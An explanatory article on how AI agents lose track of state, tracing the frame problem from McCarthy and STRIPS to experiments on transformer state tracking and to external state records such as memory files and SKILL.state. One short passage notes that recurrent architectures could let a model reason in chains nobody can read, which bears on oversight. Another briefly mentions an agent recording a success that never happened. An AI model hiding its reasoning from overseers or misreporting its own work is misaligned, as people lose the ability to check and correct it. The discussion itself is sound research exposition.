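# External state as a remedy for persistence failures in AI agents

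## The frame problem and the state an agent must keep

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps, acting on an environment and reading what comes back. In most current agents a large language model chooses the actions, and the environment may be a file system, a web browser, a customer database or a game. To act well at step fifty, the agent has to know which facts from earlier steps still hold, which have changed, and which of its own actions took effect. A mistake about any of these is a persistence failure. Builders of agents usually respond with external state, which means keeping this information outside the model. The model writes it down as it works, keeps it in files, or reads it again from the environment. How far external state cures persistence failures is disputed, and part of the dispute is older than language models. Researchers met the same difficulty in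 the 1960s, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic, and named it the frame problem.

### Fluents, actions and frame axioms

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem in 1969. Their formalism, the situation calculus, represents the world as a series of situations, each the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a whole situation, so the formalism uses facts about situations. A fluent is a fact about the environment that can change over time, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. Formally, it is a function from situations to values. The term result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s.

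Take a file system with three files, A, B and C. Each file has a location, which is either the drafts folder or the archive folder, and a lock, which is on or off. That makes six fluents. An agent can move, lock or unlock each file, which makes nine actions. Suppose that each action changes exactly one fluent. Nine effect statements then cover everything the actions do. Two of them are:

`location(A, result(move(A, archive), s)) = archive`

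`locked(B, result(lock(B), s)) = true`

Suppose all three files start in drafts with their locks off, and the agent locks B and then moves A to the archive. The nine effect statements do not imply that B is still locked, though anyone would conclude that it is. One statement gives the state of B's lock immediately after the locking, and another gives A's location after the move, but none connects B's lock before the move with B's lock after it, so the logic allows that moving A unlocked B. Of the six fluents, only A's location can be derived for the final situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a similar example, in which someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. The effect formulae imply that the object is in the garden, but they do not determine its colour.

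The obvious repair is to add frame axioms. A frame axiom is an explicit statement that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, for instance:

`locked(B, result(move(A, archive), s)) = locked(B, s)`

Nine actions and six fluents form 54 pairs. In nine of them, the action changes the fluent. Each of the other 45 needs a frame axiom to record that it does not. The description therefore has five frame axioms for every effect statement, and the ratio grows with the number of files. With n files there are 2n fluents, 3n actions and 3n(2n − 1) frame axioms, so a folder of 100 files needs 59,700 frame axioms and 300 effect statements.

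Variables shorten the list. In *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1987) wrote out the frame axioms for moving and painting blocks in four lines, since a variable can stand for any block. Variables also reduce the 45 axioms for the files to six, one for each pairing of a kind of action (move, lock, unlock) with a kind of property (location, lock). But the list still grows with each new kind of action or property. Giving every file an owner requires three more axioms, although none of the actions affects ownership. McCarthy thought the problem most severe for large databases of common sense knowledge, which have many kinds of event and many kinds of property. He also remarked that "persistence problem", a more recent name, might be the better one.

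Frame axioms take effort to reason with as well as to write. McCarthy imagined a robot that must prove that a fact still holds after 1,000 actions, none of which affected it. If the robot considers the actions one at a time, the proof takes on the order of 1,000 steps. His solution was to allow statements about whole sets of fluents. If every action in the sequence only moves blocks, the robot can use one theorem to establish that the entire sequence changes only locations, then prove in a single step that no block changed colour.

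Researchers wanted a general rule to replace the list. The rule, called the persistence assumption or the common sense law of inertia, is that a fluent keeps its value unless there is reason to think that something changed it. Classical logic cannot express this directly, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion, and discovering a change should remove the conclusion that the fluent kept its value. Logicians developed non-monotonic logics to allow for this, while others reorganised the axioms so that each fluent has one statement of everything that can change it (a successor state axiom). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the technical problem as more or less solved. It treats separately the wider question that philosophers also call the frame problem, which is how a mind could tell which of its beliefs an action bears on.

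### The STRIPS copying rule

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program for a robot that had to find its way around and rearrange objects. The program took a simpler approach than an earlier system by Green, which put everything into logic, including special axioms for the relations that each action leaves unchanged. After every move of the robot, Green's system might have to prove again that a box was still where it had been.

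STRIPS handles changes of state outside the logic. Its world model is a set of statements that hold at one time. Each action has a precondition, a delete list (statements that the action makes false, or at least doubtful) and an add list (statements that it makes true). To find the next state, the program copies the current model, removes the statements on the delete list and inserts those on the add list, so every other statement carries over.

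In the file example, the description of moving A to the archive has "A is in drafts" on its delete list and "A is in the archive" on its add list. The other five facts are copied unchanged into the new state. Nine such descriptions replace nine effect statements and 45 frame axioms. The general approach is to change the parts of the model that the action is known to affect and leave the rest alone. Drew McDermott later called this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

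In McCarthy's assessment, STRIPS solved the frame problem by restricting itself to facts about a single situation, so it could not compare one situation with another. Derived facts also need special care. If the model contains the statement that A and B are in the same folder, moving A can make that statement false, but the description of the move does not mention it. Nilsson and Fikes therefore stored with each derived statement the basic statements it depends on, and had the program check that all of these were still in the model before using the derived one. Their deletion rule sometimes removed statements that were still true, which they accepted in order to guarantee that a consistent model would stay consistent.

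In STRIPS, Nilsson and Fikes also distinguished the operator, which changes the model during planning, from the routine, which makes the robot act. The copied model is therefore a prediction, and it is correct only if the routine makes every change listed in the operator's description and no others.

The ramification problem is that no one can reasonably list every indirect effect of an action. *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing* (Thielscher, 1995) illustrates it with a switch and a light bulb. Toggling the switch directly changes only the switch's position, so a rule that copies everything else from the previous state leaves the bulb as it was. Thielscher keeps the copying rule but then applies causal rules to correct the copy until it satisfies the general constraints again. Similarly, if an archive folder automatically locks every file that arrives, moving file A there changes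 two fluents, its location and its lock status, though the description of the move lists only the location.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every precondition for an action. McCarthy observed in *Circumscription* (1980) that crossing a river by rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, and that someone will always think of another requirement. Moving A may likewise require that A is not locked, the archive exists, the disk has room and the agent's account has permission.

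### Language model agents

A program like STRIPS keeps its world model in a data structure that it consults and updates, but a language model agent has no such structure unless someone supplies one. The language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes an application that sends the model a task and descriptions of tools it can use. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a structured request such as "move file A to the archive". The application carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

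The model keeps no state of its own between these calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so the application sends the full history with each request. A beta option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation so that the application sends only new messages, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. In either case, the text of the conversation carries over, not a model of the file system. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that such an agent's apparent persistence depends on how the earlier text is appended, summarised or cut. If a summary leaves out a decision, the agent may later reverse it.

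Forty steps into a task, then, the state of the three files is implicit state, meaning that no line states it and the model has to work it out from a history of events, such as B being locked at step 2 and A being moved at step 5. To find C, the model must locate the last event that affected C and infer that nothing has moved it since. This is the persistence assumption again, except that no one has written it into the system as a rule. During a call, the network's activations (the numerical values it computes on the way to an output) may well encode where C is, but the application has only the text once the call is over.

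### Four kinds of persistence failure

An agent can lose track of a fact that is still true. Suppose it locks file B at step 2, works on files A and C for thirty steps, and then tells the user that no files are locked. Nothing happened to B in the meantime, so it is still locked. Frame axioms exist to support this kind of conclusion, which the agent missed.

An agent can also keep an outdated fact. For example, file A is in drafts for the first twenty steps, and its path there appears in the history a dozen times. The agent moves A to the archive and receives a confirmation, but five steps later it tries to open A in drafts. It has applied the persistence assumption to A's old location even though the history records the move.

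In another kind of failure, the agent relies on an intended effect that never occurred. It tries to move C to the archive, but another program has locked C, and the tool returns an error in the middle of a long output or merely acknowledges the request. The agent proceeds as if the move had succeeded. If it then deletes the drafts folder, it deletes C too. This is an example of the qualification problem, because the move had a precondition that the agent's plan didn't account for.

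Last, an agent can overlook a side effect of its own action, which is known as the ramification problem. For example, the agent moves A to the archive, and the archive locks A on arrival. The tool correctly reports the move but doesn't mention the lock, so the agent continues to treat A as unlocked. The agent's information also becomes outdated if a colleague unlocks B from another computer. Both are silent changes, meaning changes in the environment that no message, error or log reports to the agent.

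These cases need different remedies. When an agent loses track of B's lock or looks for A in its old folder, the history already contains the right answer, and a model that read its history perfectly would not make the mistake. A silent change leaves no trace in the history, so the agent can discover it only by checking the file system again. A failed action belongs with the first kind if the tool reported the failure and with the second if it didn't. A written list of locks might well preserve the fact about B through thirty steps of other work, but it would preserve the false entry about A just as well.

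### Scratchpads, memory files and re-queries

A scratchpad is text that the model writes while it works. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the term for language models in *Show Your Work*. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to write out intermediate steps before answering, and found large improvements on tasks that ranged from long addition to executing computer programs. Executing a program by hand is similar to tracking files, since each assignment changes one variable and leaves the others alone. McCarthy explained the word "frame" by comparison with a coordinate frame or a program's list of variables, where one entry can change while the rest keep their values.

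The file agent's scratchpad might contain the line "A archive, unlocked; B drafts, locked; C drafts, unlocked", which the model writes out again after every action. This is the STRIPS rule again, with a language model doing the copying. The state is kept in the conversation text, and only the model updates it. Nothing checks the copy, so the model can lose the fact that B is locked. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) says scratchpads make intermediate state more persistent but neither constrain nor validate the transition from one state to the next. How long the line survives depends on the provider. Anthropic strips the thinking text of earlier turns from the input to later ones for some Claude models but keeps it for others, in which case the customer pays for it again as input with each later request.

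A memory file is a stored note that the agent can read in later steps or sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a directory and six commands to view, create, edit, extend, delete and rename files. The model issues the commands, and the application runs them on storage that the developer controls, so the notes outlast the conversation. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling the model to check the directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context might disappear at any moment, along with any unrecorded progress.

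Scratchpad lines and memory files are both state records, written statements of how the environment stands. A memory file keeps the state in separate storage, but the model still decides what goes into it. The note about B's lock doesn't update when the lock changes. If a colleague unlocks B, the note becomes a stale record, which was true when the model wrote it but is now false and stays false until someone rewrites it. A record may also be false from the start, if the model notes a success that never happened. To guard against this in long software projects, Anthropic advises that the agent mark a feature complete only after an end-to-end test confirms that it works.

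Instead of keeping a record, the agent can re-query the environment, using a tool to read the fact again. For instance, it can list the archive to see whether A is there. Neither the model nor the developer has to maintain a copy of the state, because the environment holds it and keeps it current: the file system updates A's location when it moves A. But there must be a tool that reads the fact, and the agent must call it. The answer is then added to the history, where it can go out of date like any other entry.

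Re-querying also recovers only state that exists in the environment. Suppose a user asks the agent to secretly pick one of the three files and answer yes-or-no questions until the user guesses which. The pick changes none of the six fluents, so no directory listing can recover it. If the model wrote its choice in a memory file, or in a scratchpad that the application keeps, later calls can read it there. If the choice appeared only in thinking text that the provider strips, it is gone by the next turn. The model then receives only the questions and answers, and can at best name a file that fits them. That file may not be the one it first picked, and if the model never wrote a choice down, the text does not show whether it made one.

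Unfinished plans are a similar but less extreme case. The file system shows that A is in the archive, but not that the agent intends to move C there next and leave B where it is. The agent's own record is the primary source for this kind of state, and the environment contains nothing to check it against.

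## The case for leaving state inside the model

A model that read its history perfectly would not lose track of B's lock or look for A in its old folder. If training can produce such a model, a written list of locks is only a temporary aid.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) regard written state as a symptom of bad design. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, they call it a "cop out" to have a model write down inferences that people make automatically. Someone reading a novel, for example, doesn't keep repeating how two characters are related. Written reasoning also uses computation and fills up the context, the text that a model can read at once. They would prefer a network that carries state forward in its activations, but they think ordinary transformers are badly designed for this. Even so, transformers can learn to track some kinds of state very well.

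### Composing a sequence of swaps

In the clearest demonstration, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models to read a list of reorderings of three or five objects and give the current order after each one. Many other state tracking problems can be converted into the five-object version, so the task is less artificial than it looks. Most runs used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, and some used GPT-2. The sequences were 100 steps long.

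Suppose four files are in the order ABCD, and someone swaps positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 4. A person would probably update the order after each swap: BACD, BADC, BDAC, CDAB. Each order depends on the one before, so this takes four rounds. Li and colleagues found no evidence that their models update the order one swap at a time.

Some models learned the "associative algorithm", which combines neighbouring swaps first. The first two swaps together exchange the files within each half of the row, and the last two together reverse the whole row. The network can compute both effects at the same time, without first computing where any file is. A second round combines them, so ABCD becomes BADC and then, reversed, CDAB. Each round doubles the number of swaps covered, so four swaps need two rounds and 100 need seven. The network's intermediate results describe what a run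 of swaps does, and it may never represent the order of the files after the third swap.

Other models learned a parity-associative algorithm, which first computes parity, meaning whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A transformer can do this in its early layers. Four swaps is an even number, which rules out 12 of the 24 possible orders, including BACD. The model then finds the right order among the other 12 with a pairwise procedure like the one above. Two training runs that differed only in the order of their examples could produce different algorithms.

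Both kinds of model were perfectly accurate on sequences up to about the length they had trained on. Accuracy fell steeply on longer sequences, though the associative models generally stayed accurate for longer. This is a problem for an agent, whose history may grow well beyond the lengths it saw in training. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* also leaves open whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

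### What a model works out before anyone asks

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, looked for state in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no special training in tracking it. Liu gave the model short stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. After every sentence, a separate program (a decoder) tried to recover each object's location from the model's activations. Simple decoders that predicted the location directly were right 42% to 52% of the time. Liu then built a decoder that predicted where each person was and who held each object, and worked out the objects' locations from that. This decoder was right 98.1% of the time, or 97.3% when it could use only the sentences so far.

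So the activations contain nearly everything needed to reconstruct the state, but the decoder did much of the reconstructing. It learned from labelled examples when a person's location changes and when it carries over. A decoder of the same type without this learned carry-over scored 46.2%. For objects, Liu supplied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is and an object that nobody holds stays where it was. The second half of that rule is the persistence assumption, which Liu wrote into the decoder much as Nilsson and Fikes wrote it into STRIPS.

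*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, examines whether a model does this composing for itself. The main results are for CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B. The models read a description of seven boxes and their contents, then a series of instructions that put objects in, take them out or move them, and then an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

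Tang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a fact from activations, on the last word of that sentence. If the model had updated every object's location while reading, each object's box should be readable there. Probes for the box of an object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Probes for only whether an object was in the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The network also did not step through the queried box's earlier contents from one layer to the next. It apparently gathers the relevant events in parallel once the question identifies the box. Probes this simple can miss information, and Liu's results suggest that a more elaborate decoder would find more, but the finding fits the low scores that Liu got when reading locations directly.

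The models handled a removal mainly by marking the object's name, with too little regard for the box it came from. Tang and colleagues predicted specific errors from this and then found them. If a hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat in Box 3 should stay, but CodeLlama-13B dropped it in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and the instruction removed one of them, CodeLlama lost the other pill in 56% of cases and Llama in 27%. An agent might well make the same mistake in a project with a README file in every folder. Scale helped most when an instruction put a removed object back in a different box, where CodeLlama failed in 62% of cases and the larger Llama in 1%.

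Slight changes in wording can also disrupt a model's representation of a situation. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made minimal edits to conversations, such as negating a verb, and counted a model as right only if it answered correctly for the original and all its edited versions. None of the ten models they tested passed on more than 49% of the hand-edited sets, but all ten were small or old.

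For an agent, the more serious problem is that often no query specifies which part of the state matters. The words "Box 1 contains the" indicate which events the model should gather. But suppose a user tells the file agent to tidy up, and it is about to delete the drafts folder. Whether this is safe depends on whether C ever left the folder, and the text contains no question about C. Tang and colleagues note that current models tend to compute only what is relevant to their goal, which may leave the rest of the state untracked when no query is specified. They studied sentence completion, so applying this to agents is an inference. It is partly supported by a file lock experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), where Qwen3-8B tended to act on outdated lock values when it had no written reasoning.

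*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) includes a preliminary test on agents that output one action at a time without writing any reasoning. A pretrained model already carried part of the hidden state over short stretches. After further training on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the amount of state recovered depended much more on how long the agent had to keep count than on model size.

### The limit on serial computation

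A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a layer computes activations from the results of the layer below, for that token and all earlier ones. It can't use results from the layers above. If each step of a computation needs the result of the previous step, the computation has to move up through the layers and end at the top one. A longer history gives every layer more input without increasing the number of layers.

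A model can work around its fixed number of layers by writing down intermediate results. Each token it produces becomes input for the next one, and the model can use all its layers again. A model that has written "BADC" after two swaps can start the third from that arrangement in its lowest layers, and can repeat this for as long as it keeps writing.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit as the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B at its maximum context length, the chain has at most 11,662 operations, and doubling the text length raises that bound by only 20. The bound for the 1B version is 4,490. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives 21,235 for a newer model,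 Gemma 4 26B A4B. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a related measure should grow slowly as standard transformers get bigger. A single layer takes many of these operations, so the figures can't be read as a number of file moves.

For an agent with a folder of files, this matters less than it might seem. A file's location depends only on the last event that moved it, so the model can look up that event and ignore the others. Mozer and colleagues think transformers do as well as they do because they can often turn state tracking into retrieval. Even long sequences of swaps need few layers, since the pairwise method covers twice as many swaps with each extra round. But the theoretical results show only that a suitable network exists. Training may not find it, and the models that failed just past their training length had evidently learned a narrower method.

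The limit should matter more when the effect of each action depends on the current state in a complicated way. For example, if a model is given fifty instructions like "swap the oldest file in drafts with the largest one in the archive", it must know what is in both folders before it can tell which files to swap.

### Tests on larger models

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested five models on three simple tasks: tracking people who swap places in a line, people who swap the objects they hold, and switches that turn lights on and off. Each task had 50 episodes, with up to ten updates in each, followed by a question about the result. Almost every model was nearly perfect when there were no updates, so they understood the tasks. After two swaps of places, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral scored about 50%, no better than a program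 that ignores the updates.

GPT-4o was right at least 90% of the time on every task and at every length, even without an instruction to reason. But its replies still grew longer with the number of updates (a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.91 when the prompt asked for reasoning), so its accuracy is not strong evidence of internal tracking. Llama 3 70B wrote less without the instruction, and the correlation was 0.35. Adding the instruction raised its accuracy after ten updates from 52% to 84% on the line task, from 24% to 62% on the held-objects task and from 68% to 98% on the lights task.

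Models also did better when people moved a given number of steps than when they swapped places. In their written answers, the models often added up all of one person's moves, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, without following the events in order. This shortcut doesn't work for swaps, because each person's new position depends on where the other was standing.

A harder test is the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles into order on a three-by-three board. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave the same 50 puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, without code or other tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% with a prompt that demonstrated a search method. Gemini solved one puzzle and Llama none, mostly because they made illegal moves. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when it was allowed up to three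 more attempts, each starting from the last valid board with a description of the error and the length of the shortest solution. Each solved puzzle took it 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average.

Schepanowski and Ling then took over most of the state tracking. At every turn, the model received the current board, a list of the valid moves and its own previous move, and had to choose one move. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every trial, while GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the 50-move limit. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are poor planners as well as poor trackers, which seems right but incomplete. The listed inputs omit the boards before the last move and the plan behind it, so a model may have had to start planning afresh each time. GPT-5-Thinking did far better when it could work out the whole solution in one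 reply. All the models except Llama could also write hidden reasoning before they answered, so their failures are not a clean test of what activations alone can hold.

### Holding an unspoken number

In all these tests, the text contains the information the model needs. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when it does not. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a stock reply confirming that the model had done so, they asked whether it was a particular number, such as 4. They repeated the question for each number in 200 separate trials. If a model picks one number each time and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1.

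For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less, meaning they answered no to nearly everything. A few came close to 1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but it scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the good result for 1 to 10 was probably luck. There was little sign that models stored a number in their activations while processing the stock reply and retrieved it at later tokens, though this is possible in principle.

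A second experiment had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never finished a game. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored choice, but their control experiment suggests that this is only part of the cause. GPT-4o finished only 27.5% of games even when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings.

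The third experiment used a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, repeats the list, and follows instructions to shuffle it, set one number aside and discard the rest until one is left. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number always matches the one set aside. Most models without written reasoning got a match less than 6% of the time, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, got one 26% of the time. Models trained to write long reasoning could look up the numbers in their own text, and their success rates ranged from 36% for o4-mini to 97% for o3-mini and 100% for DeepSeek-R1.

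A newer model can still make this kind of mistake. Mozer and colleagues show a game in which Gemini 3 Fast said its number was lower than 41, then said it was higher than 70. Gemini 3 Thinking wrote down 42 as its number, but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, even though the written number was in its input. Each example is a single conversation, and in the second the model kept a record but failed to use it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues that such games require a private working memory.

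A file agent's history shows each move and lock, so most of what the agent tracks is not secret in this way. The results apply more directly to its unwritten plans, since the next call may have no record of them.

### Recurrent alternatives

Models are getting better at working without written reasoning, though more slowly than with it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a person. The length of task that models can complete without written reasoning takes about twice as long to double as in an earlier estimate for software tasks with written reasoning. The paper attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, but even the slow end of its projected range has models completing tasks of almost ten minutes without it by 2030. These benchmarks are general and provide little evidence about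 state tracking.

A change of architecture could matter more. A recurrent network passes its activations from one step to the next, so a fixed number of layers doesn't limit how many times it can update its state. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a language model trained to update such a state while it reads. On tasks like tracking a bit that keeps flipping, it handled sequences longer than its training examples better than a model that reasoned in text. Mozer and colleagues warn that some popular designs don't help, because running the same layers several times adds only a finite amount of depth. Designs that can track state indefinitely must process training text in order rather than all at once, which makes them slow to train. Mozer and colleagues suggest adding the recurrence only late in training.

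Brown-Cohen and colleagues would see the change as a loss, because a recurrent model could do long chains of reasoning that nobody can read. They suggest developers may want to avoid such architectures for this reason. A user can open a memory file and see that the agent believes B is locked, but activations are much harder to inspect. If a colleague unlocked B without telling the agent, the activations would also be no more reliable than the file.

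## The case for writing the state down

Most software stores its state, so it never has to work it out from a log. A chess program, for example, stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move, as did one that Alan Turing designed in 1949. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models make so many strange errors because they lack a comparable world model, which he defines as a persistent, stable, updatable representation of some set of entities, such as a database of people and their addresses. Nobody can point to where a language model stores information about one person, or to the procedure that updates that information.

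Chess is his main example. ChatGPT explained correctly that a queen cannot jump over a knight, yet tried to make that move in a game. It handled openings well enough because so many recorded games start the same way, but it lost track of the game once the position was new.

Marcus exaggerates when he writes that language models never form a proper model of anything. Liu's decoder recovered almost every object's location from Qwen2.5-7B's activations, and Marcus's chess examples come from models that are now old. Marcus's point about updating is stronger. No one can change one fact in a network's activations and be confident that the rest stays as it was, whereas in a written record this takes a single edit.

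Agent builders have mostly had the language model write out its world model as text. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (Fang, 2024) describes Statler, a robot system in which a second language model keeps a summary of the state. In one scene where a block is out of sight, a system without the summary leaves the block out of its answer, while Statler still counts it. In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) propose that a model list a problem's entities, state variables, actions and constraints before planning, much as STRIPS users had to. Their evidence is thin because they rated selected outputs themselves, on scales such as low, medium and high.

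### The update cycle

Suppose the file agent has to move A and C to the archive, and its record reads:

`A: drafts, unlocked; B: drafts, locked; C: drafts, unlocked`

The agent reads the record and asks to move A. The application carries out the request and returns a confirmation as the observation. The model then proposes a change to the record, "A: archive". A validator checks that A exists, that the archive is a real folder and that the observation reports the move. If these checks pass, the application commits the change and copies the other five facts as they were, so the next step will read the new version.

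Next the agent tries to move C, but another program has locked the file and the tool returns an error. The model may overlook the error and propose the entry "C: archive", as if the move had succeeded. A validator can catch the mistake by comparing the proposed entry with the tool's output, and the model then corrects the entry to "C: drafts, locked". Because the entry shows that C is still in the drafts folder, the agent has a reason not to delete that folder.

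Ordinary code carried B's lock through both steps, so the model did not have to remember it. This is the copying rule of STRIPS, except that a STRIPS system's designers wrote the add and delete lists in advance, and here the model writes them as it goes. The cycle's protection depends on the validator. One that checks only the format would accept "C: archive", because the archive is a valid location. If the archive locks A on arrival without reporting it, even a validator that checks entries against the tool's message will miss the lock, and the entry for A will become stale.

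### StateAct

Rozanov and Rei (2024) tried an early form of this, without the validator, in *StateAct*. Their agent begins every turn by restating its goal and current state, then reasons and chooses an action. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game in which a household robot does chores such as putting a clean tomato in the fridge. The state includes the robot's location, what it is carrying and where it has been.

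With GPT-3.5, the agent completed 77% of tasks and took 19 steps on average. The same model completed 64% and averaged 31 steps with ReAct, a standard design that alternates reasoning and actions and keeps the whole history in the prompt. Rozanov and Rei also compared the state lines with the output of a simple rule-based tracker, and the two matched 88% of the time.

It is less clear that writing down the state caused the improvement. Across five open models, ReAct averaged 58% on ALFWorld. Adding only the state lines left the average at 58%, adding only the goal raised it to 65%, and adding both raised it to 66%. Nearly all of the gain on these models therefore came from the reminder of the goal. In TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft, the state lines alone raised the average from 23% to 34%, more than the goal alone or the two together.

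### SKILL.state

StateAct adds a record to a history that keeps growing. Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026), in *SKILL.state*, remove the history. At each step the model receives the procedure it has to follow, the current state record and the latest observation, and nothing else. It replies with some reasoning, an action and a patch, which is a short list of changes to the record. The program validates the patch and merges it:

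`new record = old record ⊕ patch`

The symbol ⊕ means that new values replace old ones, an empty value deletes an entry, and every other entry stays unchanged. The program then permanently discards the reasoning.

One test is a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves, where the agent stores, ships and moves items in response to messages. When a customer orders item 12, the model finds in the record that the item is on shelf 42. In the same reply, it issues the command to ship the item and removes the item from that shelf's entry. So the program commits the patch before the action has run, unlike in the file example. If the shipment fails, the record is briefly wrong, and the model must restore an entry it can no longer see, using whatever information the error message contains.

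Badhe and colleagues compared the system with two agents, one that saw only the history and one that also saw a record. Each score is the share of events the agent handled correctly. The repository test simulates a software project with branches, proposed changes and automatic tests.

| Test | Model | History only | History and record | Record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 100 steps | Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 91% | 94% |
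| Warehouse, 200 steps | Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 88% | 94% |
| Repository, 100 steps | Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 63% | 78% |
| Warehouse, 100 steps | Gemma 4 31B | 21% | 42% | 42% |
| Warehouse, 100 steps | Qwen3 8B | 15% | 31% | 34% |

In the warehouse, most of the improvement came from having a record at all. In the repository, removing the history helped more than adding the record did, perhaps because one merge can make many earlier messages obsolete. But in a repository test of only 25 steps, the agent with both the history and the record scored 94%, while the agent with only the record scored 88%.

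Writing the state down greatly reduces token use. Total use grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when every prompt contains all the earlier steps, but only in proportion to the number of steps when the prompt contains a fixed-size record instead. Over 100 warehouse steps, the agent with only the history used about 1,245,000 tokens, while SKILL.state used about 65,000.

A short prompt is not enough by itself. Badhe and colleagues also cut the history down to about the size of the record, and the score over 100 steps fell to 18% when they kept only the most recent turns and to 22% when they used an automatic compression tool. A running summary with a size limit scored 52%, still far below the record's 94%. An item that arrived at step 3 may matter again at step 90, and of these short prompts, only the record reliably keeps the item's shelf number.

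The gains also appeared on public benchmarks with Gemini 3 Flash. On 100 hacking challenges, SKILL.state solved 54%, while the agent with only the history solved 43% and used 2.5 times as many tokens. SKILL.state used the same five-field record format for all 100 challenges, with fields such as tested hypotheses and working directory. On a simulated retail help desk, SKILL.state succeeded 58% of the time and the history-only agent 48%, but SKILL.state used only 23% fewer tokens.

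For the weaker models, adding the record doubled a very low score, and also dropping the history made little difference. Badhe and colleagues found that 68% of Gemma's errors were updates that overwrote or deleted entries that should have stayed. The validator rejects malformed patches, but a well-formed patch can still destroy a true entry, and with the history gone there is no other copy.

In another experiment, the warehouse changed without any action by the agent, for example when someone else moved an item. The agents with a history kept using the old location for five to eight turns. SKILL.state corrected its record immediately, but only because it had received an alert about the change, so the experiment did not test unannounced changes. Every version failed when a customer cancelled an order.

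Discarding the history is safe only if everything that will matter later gets into the record when it first appears. Badhe and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail. Suppose the file agent is renaming drafts at step 4 when it receives a message that the archive locks files on arrival, and it leaves this out of the record. At step 30 the agent needs that fact and can't look it up. The approach also doesn't suit tasks where nobody knows in advance what fields the record should have, or tasks about the history itself, such as explaining why the agent moved a file.

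### Prose or structured fields

The file record could be a sentence ("A and C are in drafts; B is there too, but locked") or a table of fields and values. *State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) compared such formats on seven open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

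Prose was the safest choice. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.67 out of 1 with the position in prose, 0.27 with a dictionary (a list of named fields, as in JSON) and 0.22 with a grid of numbers. In the grid, some models mistook −1, which marked an empty space, for a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B did somewhat better with the dictionary, at 0.45 compared with 0.33, though the difference was not statistically significant. Wong and colleagues suspect that training on code and structured output is the reason.

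In these comparisons, a program wrote the descriptions and the model only read them, but an agent that keeps its own record also has to write the format. In SKILL.state's error logs for Gemma, about a third of the errors came from malformed JSON or from confusing lists with dictionaries. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, since they constantly make structured tool calls. Ordinary code can merge fields, carry over unchanged ones and reject a folder that doesn't exist, whereas a language model has to do all of that with prose. A reading test can't show this advantage of fields.

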